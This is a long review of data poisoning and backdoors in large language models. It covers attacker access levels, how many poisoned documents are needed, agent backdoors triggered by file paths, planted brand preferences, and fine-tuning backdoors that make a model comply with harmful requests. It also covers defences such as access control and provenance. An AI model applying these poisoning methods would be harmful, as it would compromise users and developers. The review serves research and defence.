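# Data poisoning of large language models: what access an attacker needs, and what access controls and provenance change

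## What data poisoning is and where data enters a language model

Data poisoning is the deliberate addition or alteration of data so that a model that trains on it, or consults it, behaves as the attacker wants. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, each consist of billions of numbers called weights. A developer sets the weights by running the model over text and adjusting them little by little until the model predicts the text better. The model's behaviour comes from this data rather than from rules written by a programmer, so a person who can change the data has some chance of changing the behaviour.

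An attacker's chance of poisoning a model depends on which data they can reach. Some training text comes from public pages where anyone can post, and some comes from files that only a few employees can open. Researchers who poison a model by editing its training files show that those files affect the model, but not that an outsider could have changed them. Much of the disagreement about how serious the threat is concerns whether an outsider could.

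### How data reaches a model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer collects a very large body of text, the pretraining corpus, and trains the model to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one). NIST (2025), the US standards institute, cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights would need about 11 trillion tokens for efficient training. Most of this text comes from the web. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplies 97% of the available documents in Dolma 3, the corpus behind the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 models. Before training, software reduces each page to plain text, dropping menus and other boilerplate. It then removes duplicates, rejects pages that break simple rules about length or repetition, keeps those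 in the wanted language, and scores the rest for quality.

The makers of the best-known commercial models keep most of their training recipes private, but *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a full training sequence. Two shorter stages follow the main pretraining run. The first, midtraining, typically uses more specialised material such as code and mathematics. The second, an extension stage, prepares the model for long documents. The developer turns the text predictor into an assistant only after these stages.

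That work begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on example requests paired with the answers the developer wants. The fine-tuning set is tiny compared with the pretraining corpus, but even a curated set can contain material from the public. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), an experiment that followed the Olmo 3 recipe, lists 2.1 million examples for this stage. Of these, 302,406, or about one in seven, come from WildChat, a collection of conversations between members of the public and a chatbot.

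The next stage is training on preferences. The data are pairs of answers to the same request, with one marked as better; the same recipe uses 150,000 pairs. Developers use the pairs in one of two ways. In the older method, which NIST illustrates with OpenAI's InstructGPT, they use human comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to score any answer. The newer method, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and adjusts the language model's weights from the pairs themselves. In both methods, a person who only clicks on the better answer contributes training data.

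Reinforcement learning is usually the developer's last training stage. The model generates answers, and the developer adjusts its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores can come from the reward model or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. An attacker could tamper with the prompts, the ratings used to train the reward model, or the automatic checks. After release, a company that adopts the model may fine-tune it again on a small dataset of its own.

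The retrieval store is the one entry point that involves no training. It is a collection of documents (a company's manuals, a set of medical articles, sometimes the live web) that a system searches when a user asks a question. The system passes the question and the best-matching documents to the model, which uses both to write its answer without any change to its weights. A document can therefore affect answers within a minute of being added to the store, while text planted on a web page can affect the weights only after a crawl and a training run, which may take months or never happen.

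### What the attacker is after

Poisoners usually have one of three aims. The most studied is a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input. On other inputs the model works as before, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor. The trigger can be a rare string of characters or something less literal. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) describes triggers that consist of a sentence's syntax. Researchers score a backdoor on its attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the intended behaviour appears, and on clean performance, which is how well the model still does when no trigger is present.

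A second aim is to plant a belief or preference. Graf and colleagues trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival, using pairs such as Boeing and Airbus, and then checked which name the model rated as more likely in a favourable sentence. This kind of attack needs no secret trigger, since any user who asks about the subject may see the result. It is also harder to recognise, because the planted text can look like ordinary opinion.

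The remaining aim is to make the model less accurate or less useful in general. The categories overlap in practice. For example, an attacker might plant a backdoor that damages quality by making the model answer with nonsense whenever a certain phrase comes up.

Data poisoning differs from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model is processing and the model follows them immediately.

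That line is clear enough for training data but less clear for retrieval stores. NIST reserves the term data poisoning for attacks in which an adversary controls part of the training data. It classifies the poisoning of a retrieval system's documents as indirect prompt injection, because the attacker alters a resource that the model reads in use. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* (2025), an entry in a security foundation's list of ten main risks, defines the term more broadly, to include embedding data, the numerical form in which many retrieval stores hold their text. The broader definition is more useful for a question about access, because a false document in a store need not contain any instruction, and an organisation guards the store with the same tools as its training files.

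### Five levels of access

Papers on poisoning attacks differ greatly in how much access they assume the attacker has. *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2025) sorts them by this assumption and finds that most assume the attacker can insert or modify some of the data, while a few assume complete control of both data and model. It criticizes the papers for seldom justifying the assumption. Grouping attacks into five levels, from least access to most, makes it easier to see how much access a given result depends on.

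1. A public contributor can add text to pages that other people own. Someone who comments under a news article is the everyday case. Graf and colleagues study this attacker, who has no access to training code, data or weights and does not know which pages a crawler will take, but can try out text on publicly released filters.
2. A source owner runs a site that crawlers visit, such as a hobbyist with a blog about old cars. The owner controls whole pages and can change them between one crawl and the next. Buying a lapsed domain that a published dataset still points to gives a stranger the same position.
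3. A supplier provides data that the developer has asked for or chosen to use. Examples are a contractor whose staff rate answers and a volunteer who maintains a public dataset. The developer has some reason to trust this material, and may check it less for that reason.
4. An insider with write access is an employee who can change the stored data. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026), in *Can Open Be Too Open?*, give the example of an engineer who adds examples to the fine-tuning data so that the model more often writes code with security holes. Such a person still has to get past code review, data audits and tests before release.
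5. A controller of the training process runs the training code itself, as the engineer in charge of a training run does.

Fendley and colleagues use "data poisoning" only for attacks that change nothing but the training data, and "model poisoning" when the attacker also changes the training procedure. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026), a study of how an attacker might extract private training records, tests both. Its model poisoner can rewrite the loss function, the formula that defines what counts as an error in training, while its data poisoner can only contribute a small set of samples. The study describes the model poisoner's access as high and potentially unrealistic outside federated learning, in which many parties train parts of a shared model on their own machines. An attack that succeeds by rewriting the loss function doesn't show what a commenter or a data contractor could achieve.

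The levels apply to retrieval stores too, but text can reach the assistant in fewer steps. If an assistant searches the live web, a commenter's text may enter its store without a training run. If it searches only a hospital's internal guidelines, the commenter has no access, and the people to consider are staff with editing rights and the suppliers of the documents. He et al. emphasize that such databases are normally internal resources behind role-based access control, which grants permissions by job.

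### What has to go right for the attacker

An attack on training succeeds only if a series of conditions holds, and the attacker controls few of them.

The attacker must first put the material somewhere that feeds the training data. An employee can sometimes do this by saving a file, while a commenter has to find pages that accept comments and then wait. Zingg and colleagues note that an outside poster controls only a small fraction of the data and does not know whether or when anyone will collect what they post.

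The material must then survive collection and filtering. Graf and colleagues found that the text of online advertisements does not appear in the plain text that crawlers' tools extract, so it never reaches a corpus, whereas comments often do. They call the chance that planted text ends up in the final corpus its inclusion probability, and calculate it by multiplying the chances that the page accepts the text, that extraction keeps it, and that it passes the filters. An attacker who needs *n* poisoned documents in the corpus must therefore try about *n*/*p* pages, where *p* is the inclusion probability.

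Researchers disagree about how much filtering helps. He and colleagues count developers' thorough cleaning among the main reasons to doubt that attackers can get poison into training data. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tested this by running three published sets of poisoned text and their clean counterparts through common filters. The survival rates of poisoned and clean text never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points, probably because such filters screen for bad writing and poisoned text can be well written. These results suggest that cleaning does reduce the amount of poisoned text that gets through, but mainly because it discards so much text of every kind.

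A poisoning attack works only if enough poisoned documents reach the training data. The attack gets harder as corpora grow if it requires a fixed share of the corpus rather than a fixed number of documents. Experiments suggest that a few hundred documents can be enough to plant a simple backdoor.

What the model learns from poisoned data must also persist through later training. An attacker who poisons pretraining data needs the effect to survive every later stage, usually without knowing what data those stages use. He and colleagues argue that preference training can dilute or cancel what an attacker planted during fine-tuning, and Graf and colleagues found that planted preferences weakened after fine-tuning on clean examples. But NIST cites work in which backdoors in pretrained models survived further fine-tuning and safety training. Persistence seems to depend on the kind of behaviour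 and the training that follows, so a test on a freshly pretrained model cannot show how the finished product will behave.

Finally, something must set off the behaviour once the model is in use. A backdoor's trigger has to appear in a real input, either because the attacker can type it or because the attacker chose a phrase that ordinary users type anyway. A question on the relevant subject is enough to set off a planted preference.

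An attacker needs less to poison a retrieval store than to poison training data. The false document has to be in the store, the search has to retrieve it, and the model's answer has to follow it rather than the other retrieved documents or what the model learned in training. Retrieval depends mostly on how closely the document matches the question. The attack does not have to survive later training. Removing the poison is also easier. An operator who finds the false document can delete it, whereas Zingg and colleagues hold that the only sure way to remove a planted behaviour from a model's weights is to retrain the model from scratch.

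### Access control and provenance

Two kinds of data control, access control and provenance, bear directly on these conditions. Access control is the set of rules and tools that determine who may read, add or change data. For poisoning, the important part is the right to add or change it. Provenance is a record of where each piece of data came from, who changed it and when.

*AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency issued with the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes how an organisation can track the provenance of its data. The organisation cryptographically signs the original data, which makes any later alteration detectable, and each person who revises the data signs the revision. A ledger that accepts new entries but no deletions keeps the history, so that no single person can alter the data without leaving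 a trace. The guidance also advises organisations to protect data against insiders from the moment they take it in, and to classify it by sensitivity so that stricter access rules apply to more sensitive data.

Access controls and provenance defend against different attackers. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists access control, approval workflows, audit logs and separation of duties (no one person can both make a change and approve it) as defences against insiders. Against outsiders who influence a corpus, it lists data provenance, signed datasets, deduplication and scans for poison. This split makes sense because a commenter doesn't need write access to the developer's files when the developer's own crawler collects the comment. However, a provenance record can be accurate about which forum a paragraph came from, and when, even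 if the paragraph is false.

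## Pretraining experiments: how many poisoned documents are enough

Who could carry out a poisoning attack depends largely on how much poisoned text it needs. One person with a blog can publish a few hundred pages, whereas a tenth of a percent of a modern corpus is billions of words. To find the amount needed, researchers mix a known quantity of poisoned text into the training data, train models on it from scratch, and test for the planted behaviour. These experiments don't test whether an outsider could get that much text into a real training corpus.

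### Poison as a share of the corpus

Earlier pretraining experiments measured the amount of poison as a percentage of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens each. In most runs, 0.1% of those tokens, about 100 million, were poison. The researchers then trained every model further on clean data, using supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation as a developer would, and compared it with an unpoisoned model given the same further training.

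The researchers tested four attacks. Three were backdoors, in which a trigger should make the model produce gibberish, repeat its (possibly private) prompt, or comply with a harmful request. The fourth had no trigger and was meant to make the model favour one product over another, or state a false fact, whenever the subject came up. At 0.1% poison, every attack except the compliance backdoor persisted through the later training. The gibberish backdoor was the easiest to plant. When triggered, poisoned models answered up to 100% of prompts with nonsense, and the effect persisted even when the researchers cut the poison to 0.001%. They suspect that the compliance backdoor failed because it needs more examples, since the models did not learn to hold a coherent conversation from the poisoned chats alone.

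Zhang and colleagues count an attack as persistent if the poisoned model differs measurably from the clean one after post-training. So 0.1% is the dose at which they could detect an effect, and it may not be enough to give an attacker reliable control.

The experiment could not show whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the training data or a fixed amount, because every model read the same 100 billion tokens. If the requirement is a percentage, the threat to large models looks remote. NIST cites 11 trillion training tokens for a model of 520 billion weights, of which 0.1% would be 11 billion tokens and 0.001% would be 110 million.

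### A constant number of documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the number of poisoned documents from their share of the corpus by holding the number fixed while the corpus grew with the model. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule of thumb for making the best use of a computing budget. It also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount of text. Each of these eight set-ups received 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions, and the team repeated every combination with three random seeds (different random starting conditions), for a total of 72 models.

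The researchers planted the same behaviour as in the easiest attack of Zhang and colleagues, where the model produces gibberish after a trigger and normal text otherwise. They measured it by perplexity, a score that is higher when a language model assigns the text a lower probability. They added the trigger to 300 test prompts and recorded how much the perplexity of the output rose. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was visibly degraded.

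With 250 poisoned documents the attack succeeded at every size, and by the end of training perplexity had risen by more than 200. With 100 documents it failed at every size. A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, which gives the share for the largest model:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016% of the corpus

For the 600-million-weight model, trained on 12 billion tokens, the same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training data. The poisoned share was about 22 times smaller for the largest model than for the smallest, but the attack worked about equally well. The backdoor also appeared at a similar stage of training at every size, most consistently in the runs with 500 poisoned documents. Since the poison was spread evenly, models at the same stage had been trained on about the same number of poisoned documents but very different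 amounts of clean text.

Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution. That can't be the whole explanation, because the amount of clean text made little difference at a fixed model size, in the runs with half and double the usual corpus. A simpler reason, which probably also contributes, is that ordinary documents don't contain the trigger string, so training on more of them gives the model no evidence against what it has learned about the trigger.

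A separate set of experiments used a subtler behaviour. The researchers took a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and resumed its training on data that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poison share from 0.1% to 5%. Again the number of poisoned samples the model had read, rather than their share, predicted the attack success rate, here the share of triggered outputs that changed language. It mattered little whether the poison came early or late: copies of the model taken about a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway, and almost at the end all picked up the backdoor after four batches made up entirely of poison. (A batch is the group of samples that a model processes before each adjustment of its weights.)

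Four such batches hold about 4,100 samples, many more than 250. Part of the difference arises because the model needs more poisoned samples when they fill a larger part of each batch, possibly because learning depends on the number of separate training updates that include poisoned samples. The figure of 250 applies to one behaviour in one experimental setup. The more general finding is that the number needed for a given behaviour hardly changed as the corpus grew.

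### What the 250-document result leaves open

Gibberish is about the least demanding behaviour an attacker could want, because any nonsense will do. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it during pretraining, without first turning the model into an assistant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) says that their result makes poisoning of data pipelines more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could make a frontier model steal data. Souly and colleagues also leave to future work the question of whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned documents.

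The experiment also covered a limited range of sizes. In a corpus of 11 trillion tokens, 250 of these documents would be about 0.000004% of the text, roughly a fortieth of the lowest share tested. The flat trend up to 13 billion weights gives reason to expect the attack to work in a corpus that large, but nobody has shown that it does.

Souly and colleagues tested the gibberish backdoor on freshly pretrained models and say they did not assess whether it would survive realistic safety training. The earlier experiment partly fills this gap, because its backdoor persisted through fine-tuning and preference training when 0.001% of the 100 billion training tokens were poisoned. That is a million tokens, only about two and a half times as much poison as the 250 documents contain. However, the poison took the form of conversations, which may have helped the backdoor carry over to a chatbot.

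The German backdoor was less durable. When the researchers continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, its success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They do not say which kind of mixture lasts longest because they tested only three. They also ran a small imitation of safety training on the Pythia model, using 2,000 examples in which the model answers German questions in English, and the success rate dropped almost to zero.

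That last test favours the defender, because the training examples taught the opposite of the planted behaviour. It fairly represents a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, since safety training teaches the model to refuse them. The result is less reassuring for a backdoor that ordinary safety datasets don't address. Clean training can also help an attacker. Immediately after poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German on strings that merely resembled the trigger. Further clean pretraining soon removed most of these false activations, which made the backdoor harder for a tester to discover by accident.

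### A backdoor that reaches a finished agent

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a much more demanding attack. The target was a command-line agent, a model that carries out a user's request by issuing commands to the user's computer. The poison was meant to make the agent respond to a trigger by issuing a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. If this worked, the attacker could change the script at any time without altering the model again.

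The researchers trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, with poison inserted at random positions. They then put the models through a full post-training sequence on clean data, modeled on the Olmo 3 recipe, with supervised fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples, preference training on 9,369 pairs, and reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks. They assumed an attacker who can only add text to the pretraining corpus and does not know the model's design or conversation format.

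The researchers compared two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters that the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. The other was an ordinary file path containing a particular company's name, which a user at that company might type without any help from the attacker. The researchers also compared two ways of writing the poisoned documents. "Demonstrations" imitated conversations in which an assistant sees the trigger and issues the command. "Declarations" were ordinary-looking technical documents stating as fact that the trigger calls for the command.

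At 0.1% poison, declarations led the finished 4-billion-weight agent to issue the malicious command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts with the file path and 10.5% of prompts with the rare string, averaged over three training runs. Demonstrations reached only 3.2% and 0.0%. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training easily overwrites a pattern of response but leaves a stated "fact" intact because nothing in the clean data corrects it. Filters also can't detect declarations by looking for a conversation format, because declarations don't have one.

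Clean post-training made the backdoor more effective. After pretraining alone, the 4-billion-weight models issued the command on an average of 30.2% of the file-path prompts, ranging from 1.3% to 85.0% across the three runs. After supervised fine-tuning the average was 92.0%, and it barely changed in the remaining stages. The pretrained models had not yet learned the agent's conversation format, and they could act on the poison once fine-tuning taught them how to act as agents.

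Ordinary tests would not have exposed the poisoning. Poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks (58.5% against 58.3% at the largest size) and never issued the command in response to a set of ordinary command-line requests. When the trigger was removed from the rare-string test prompts, they issued it in at most 0.06% of samples.

Hu and colleagues argue that 32 tries is a reasonable measure because a deployed agent meets a trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. On a single try, the rates were 50.9% for the file path and 1.8% for the rare string. If every try at every prompt had an independent 1.8% chance, 32 tries would produce at least one success about 44% of the time. The actual figure was 10.5%, so the successes must have clustered in certain prompts and certain training runs. An attacker using the rare string therefore could not count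 on repeated tries to succeed. That 10.5% also varied with the random seed, from 3.8% to 20.0%.

Poisoning 0.1% of the corpus takes about 500,000 documents, since 50,000 documents made up 0.01% in the lower-dose runs. The poisoned text totals 100 million tokens, so each document averages about 200 tokens, or a couple of paragraphs. The strong result took roughly 2,000 times as many documents as the gibberish attack and more than 200 times as much text.

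Lower doses were far less effective. In one training run with 2,500 poisoned documents (0.0005% of the corpus), the rare string worked at least once in 32 tries on 1.4% of prompts, and on 0.07% of single tries. A companion run with twenty times as many poisoned documents (50,000) reached only 0.8% in 32 tries, which shows that much of the difference between such small rates is noise. The same prompts without the trigger never produced the command, so a trace of the backdoor probably survived.

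Hu and colleagues also tried 250 documents, in five single runs that together covered all three model sizes and both triggers, and the command never appeared. These runs do not contradict the 250-document result for gibberish, partly because the documents were shorter. The 250 documents held about 50,000 tokens, an eighth of what Souly and colleagues used. The run of 2,500 documents, which contained about 500,000 tokens, is the fairer comparison. That much text made models of up to 13 billion weights reliably produce gibberish when triggered, but it had almost no effect on the agent after post-training.

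An attacker with a blog might supply enough poisoned documents for the easy behaviour, but supplying half a million would take a very large site, a trusted data supplier, or software that automatically posts to other people's pages.

### Planted preferences

Graf and colleagues ran the experiment on planted brand preferences, introduced in the previous section, on models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights. For each of three pairs of companies, they mixed repeated copies of 40 short question-and-answer texts into the pretraining data. The poison made up 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of the tokens. They tested each model on 20 other texts about the same brands, comparing each text with a copy that had the names swapped. A model with no preference would score about 50%.

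With 0.1% of its pretraining data poisoned, the 1.3-billion-parameter model favoured the attacker's brand 19.0 percentage points more often than a clean model did. With 0.001% poisoned, the shift was 11.2 points. Supervised fine-tuning on clean conversations then reduced the shift at 0.1% to 2.6 points. The smallest model kept about 40% of its preference for the brand after fine-tuning, while the two largest kept less than 15%.

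In the larger models, the share of poison in the pretraining data hardly mattered after fine-tuning. The 1.3-billion-weight model ended up 2.3, 3.3 and 2.6 points above the clean one at 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1% poison. Differences this small may be mostly noise, since the test used 20 texts per pair of companies. When the poison had no labels marking the question and the answer, which makes it look most like a real comment, the shift in the fine-tuned 1.3-billion-weight model disappeared (−0.3 points).

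Multiplying out each study's figures makes it possible to compare results at similar amounts of poisoned text:

| Study | Poisoned text | Largest model at this dose | Planted behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | 420,000 tokens | 13 billion weights | Gibberish after a trigger | Works at every size; no later training |
| Hu and colleagues | about 500,000 tokens | 4 billion weights | Malicious command after a trigger | 1.4% of prompts in 32 tries, after full post-training |
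| Graf and colleagues | about 520,000 tokens | 1.3 billion weights | Preference for a brand | 11.2-point shift, then 2.3 after fine-tuning |

The same amount of poisoned text produced a reliable backdoor in one case and almost no effect in another. Any estimate of how much poison is enough must therefore specify the behaviour and the stage of training at which researchers tested for it.

### Do larger models keep more of the poison?

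Model size had opposite effects in the agent and brand experiments. With the file-path trigger, the agent attack's success rate rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion weights to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. The planted brand preferences survived fine-tuning less well as models grew. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as their own, although the brand results alone would suggest that the problem shrinks with size.

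The most likely reason is that fine-tuning affects a general preference more than a triggered command. Fine-tuning data contains many examples of how to answer questions, including requests for comparisons or opinions, and these act on the same behaviour as a planted preference. It contains few or no examples of the trigger, so it can leave the model's response to the trigger unchanged. A larger model may also be better at retaining a rule it has seen rarely, which is the explanation Hu and colleagues offer.

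The poison also differed in design. Hu and colleagues generated hundreds of thousands of documents across 20 technical fields in 50 styles, so that the documents shared only the link between trigger and command. Graf and colleagues repeated 40 short texts per experiment. A model can memorise 40 texts without generalising from them, and fine-tuning may then remove what it learned. The results for format also differed. In the agent, plain prose worked far better than imitation conversations, but among the brand texts, those with conversational labels lasted longest in the larger models.

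Some of the disagreement may come from how the studies measure the attack's effect. Counting a success in 32 tries detects behaviour that appears only occasionally. The brand test compares the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences, so it can detect a slight preference that would never change an answer, but not rare extreme outputs. The two studies also differ in how training data grows with model size. Graf and colleagues used about 40 tokens per weight for each model, so larger models were trained on more text. In the agent experiment, all three sizes were trained on the same 100 billion tokens, which is about 167 tokens per weight for the smallest and 25 for the largest. A model trained for longer relative to its size might retain rare facts differently, and the agent experiment cannot separate that effect from the effect of size itself.

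The model sizes tested overlap only between about 0.6 and 1.3 billion weights, and neither team planted the other's behaviour. Putting both kinds of poison into one family of models, with the same post-training, would do much to settle the question. For now, the evidence supports a narrower claim than either trend alone suggests: larger size did not protect models against triggered backdoors in any of these experiments, but it may help clean fine-tuning remove a diffuse bias.

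Zhang and colleagues found a partial exception even to that. The beliefs they planted persisted measurably through fine-tuning and preference training in models larger than any Graf and colleagues trained. Zhang and colleagues used 100 million poisoned tokens, about twice the highest dose in the brand experiment, and different post-training data.

### Count or share?

If the agent backdoor requires poisoning 0.1% of the training corpus, an attacker would have to supply about 50 million documents like those Hu and colleagues wrote to poison a corpus of 10 trillion tokens. If it instead requires a fixed number of documents, 500,000 would be enough for a corpus of any size.

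Their results don't settle whether the count or the share of poisoned documents matters. The main runs all used the same corpus size, so count and share changed together. A few extra runs used corpora that grew with the model. In three comparable cases, 50,000 documents with the rare-string trigger produced success rates of 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% at 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, with poison shares of 0.07%, 0.025% and 0.01%. Neither a rule based on count nor one based on share predicts a peak in the middle, even allowing for a steady effect of model size. The peak also exceeds the 1.7-billion-weight model's average of 4.0% in the main runs with ten times as many poisoned documents. Each of the three cases was a single run, and random variation between runs seems to outweigh any pattern.

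The brand experiment is more informative, although its designers set the poison as a share of the training data and did not analyse the results by quantity. The 65-million-weight model read about 260,000 poisoned tokens at 0.01% poison, and the 709-million-weight model read about 284,000 at 0.001%. Before fine-tuning, their preferences shifted by 9.5 and 11.1 points respectively. With ten times as much poison, the shifts were 18.6 and 17.6 points. When both models had 0.001% poison, the shifts were 3.0 and 11.1 points. Some other pairs of models match less closely, but quantity predicts the effect on the base models much better than share does. This extends the finding of Souly and colleagues to a behaviour with no trigger, at least before fine-tuning.

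Evidence against a constant count comes from fine-tuning, although Souly and colleagues found the same pattern there as in pretraining. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports an attack on Google's Gemma 3 that worked as well with 2,000 poisoned examples among 3,000 clean ones as with 4,000 among 6,000. The poisoned share was 40% in both cases, and the paper contrasts this result with the constant-count finding. The result shows that the constant-count rule does not hold for all poisoning, but it is weak evidence about pretraining, where the shares in question are hundreds of thousands of times smaller.

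In one experiment, adding clean data strengthened a backdoor, which suggests why clean data so often fails to dilute one. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights on 5,000 lists of numbers. A copy of the model, instructed to answer in German, had written the lists in reply to prompts that all mentioned one particular name. The lists contained no German, and after training on them alone, the model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 similar lists that the ordinary model had written for users with other names or none, the model answered in German for 72.0% of prompts that mentioned the name and for none that did not.

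Their explanation is statistical, and they support it with a simple regression model. In the poisoned examples, the name and the task always occur together, so these examples don't determine which one goes with German. Training tends to link German to the task, so there is little effect when someone asks the model about something else. Clean examples of the same task without the name show that the task alone does not go with German, which leaves the name.

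The number of poisoned examples still mattered. In a related experiment with the same total number of examples, a model that had seen 600 poisoned examples showed the planted trait in 77.3% of its answers to the trigger, compared with 7.7% for a model that had seen 100. The strengthening also depended on clean examples that closely resembled the poisoned ones, while unrelated instructions weakened the effect. Most of a web corpus resembles the poison very little, so there is no reason to expect a pretraining backdoor to grow stronger with every extra billion tokens. But the mechanism fits the flat trend that Souly and colleagues found. Text without the trigger does not counteract the trigger, and may even teach the model to show the behaviour only when the trigger is present.

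### Behaviour that never appears in the corpus

In all the pretraining experiments described so far, the gibberish, command or praise for a brand appears in the training data, so a thorough enough search could have found the planted behaviour. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) planted a response that does not appear in the training data. They chose a secret prompt and a secret response, both made of random tokens, and tried to make a model associate them without including the pair in the corpus.

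The method relies on gradients. A text's gradient is the direction in which training on it pushes a model's weights. Bouaziz and colleagues used their own model to calculate the secret pair's gradient, then searched for different texts with gradients in nearly the same direction, as measured by the cosine of the angle between them. Training on those texts moves a model towards learning the secret pair, even though the pair isn't in its training data.

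The experiments used models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion weights, trained from scratch on 5 to 10 billion tokens, of which less than 0.005% were poison. A sensitive test measured success by checking whether each token of the secret response was among the 20 that the model rated most likely to come next when given the secret prompt. An unpoisoned model with a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens would pass by luck about once in 2,500 times per token, so even a few passes are strong statistical evidence that the poisoning had an effect. In the strongest result, the probability of doing as well by luck was less than 1 in 10^55.

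Those odds concern only whether the model absorbed anything at all. A response can have all its tokens among the top 20 candidates and still be far from one the model would reliably write, let alone a command it would run. Putting the secret directly into the corpus still worked better. Bouaziz and colleagues also had a benign purpose. They present the technique as a way for a dataset's owner to prove that somebody trained a model on it, which requires only a faint but unmistakable mark.

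With the indirect method, the planted response no longer has to get past a filter that searches for it, but the attacker has to know the model's architecture and its tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. Anyone can look these up if the developer publishes them. For a private model, finding them out may require an insider. The attacker Hu and colleagues imagine doesn't need to know the architecture or the tokenizer.

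## Fine-tuning and feedback experiments: small datasets with fewer writers

Far fewer people can write to a fine-tuning set than can plant text on the web, because the set usually sits in private storage. But the set holds only thousands of examples, or at most a few million, so each one has more influence. Fifty examples make up 5% of a set of 1,000, whereas 250 documents made up less than two millionths of the largest corpus in the pretraining experiments. By this stage the model can already hold a conversation and follow instructions, so the poison only has to redirect existing abilities. Little training follows that might gradually remove the planted behaviour, and none follows if a company fine-tunes a released model and deploys it immediately.

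### A few dozen examples

Souly and colleagues repeated their experiment on fine-tuning data, again testing whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the dataset. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, on three kinds of example: ordinary requests with helpful answers, harmful questions with refusals, and harmful questions with a trigger and compliant answers. The third kind was the poison, meant to produce a model that refuses harmful requests unless the trigger is present. The researchers varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and ran each combination five times.

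The attack success rate, here the share of triggered harmful questions that the model answered, depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on the amount of clean data. The researchers used a computer search to find a simple formula for the results:

success rate ≈ 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*β*)

Here *n* is the size of the set and *β* is the number of poisoned examples. Each extra poisoned example shrinks the exponent by 14%, so the success rate rises quickly towards its ceiling of 86%. By this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. The trend is more reliable than the exact numbers. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit, and their formula for a second model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo, predicts about 35 examples when the experiments took 50 to 90.

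They fine-tuned that second model through OpenAI's public service to plant the same English-to-German backdoor they had planted in Pythia. The success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest set and 0.09% of the largest. The harmful-request backdoor also worked on this model, though it took more poisoned examples than it did on Llama. The reason is unclear because OpenAI does not publish how its service trains models.

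In Zhang and colleagues' pretraining experiment, a backdoor for harmful requests did not survive later training, even with 100 million poisoned tokens. In fine-tuning, a few dozen examples were enough to plant a similar backdoor, probably because a finished chat model can already answer such requests and has only been trained to refuse them.

The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs also depends on settings that an outsider can't see or choose, including the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, and the order of the data. In a set of 1,000 examples, raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed to attack GPT-3.5-Turbo from 90 to 20. In Llama, the attack worked best when the poisoned examples were spread evenly through the set, so shuffling the data, an ordinary precaution in training, helps the attacker. Poisoned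 examples placed at the start mostly failed, because training on the clean examples that followed erased their effect. Those placed at the end worked if there were at least 100 of them, but not when the learning rate fell towards zero over the run, as it does in many training recipes.

### Earlier attacks through open submissions

The idea that about a hundred examples might be enough to poison a model goes back to *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023). The paper studies attacks on datasets that anyone can add to. At the time, academic projects were pooling instruction examples from volunteers, and OpenAI was training on prompts its users had typed. The attacker in the paper can slip 50 to 500 examples into such a dataset but has no access to the model's weights.

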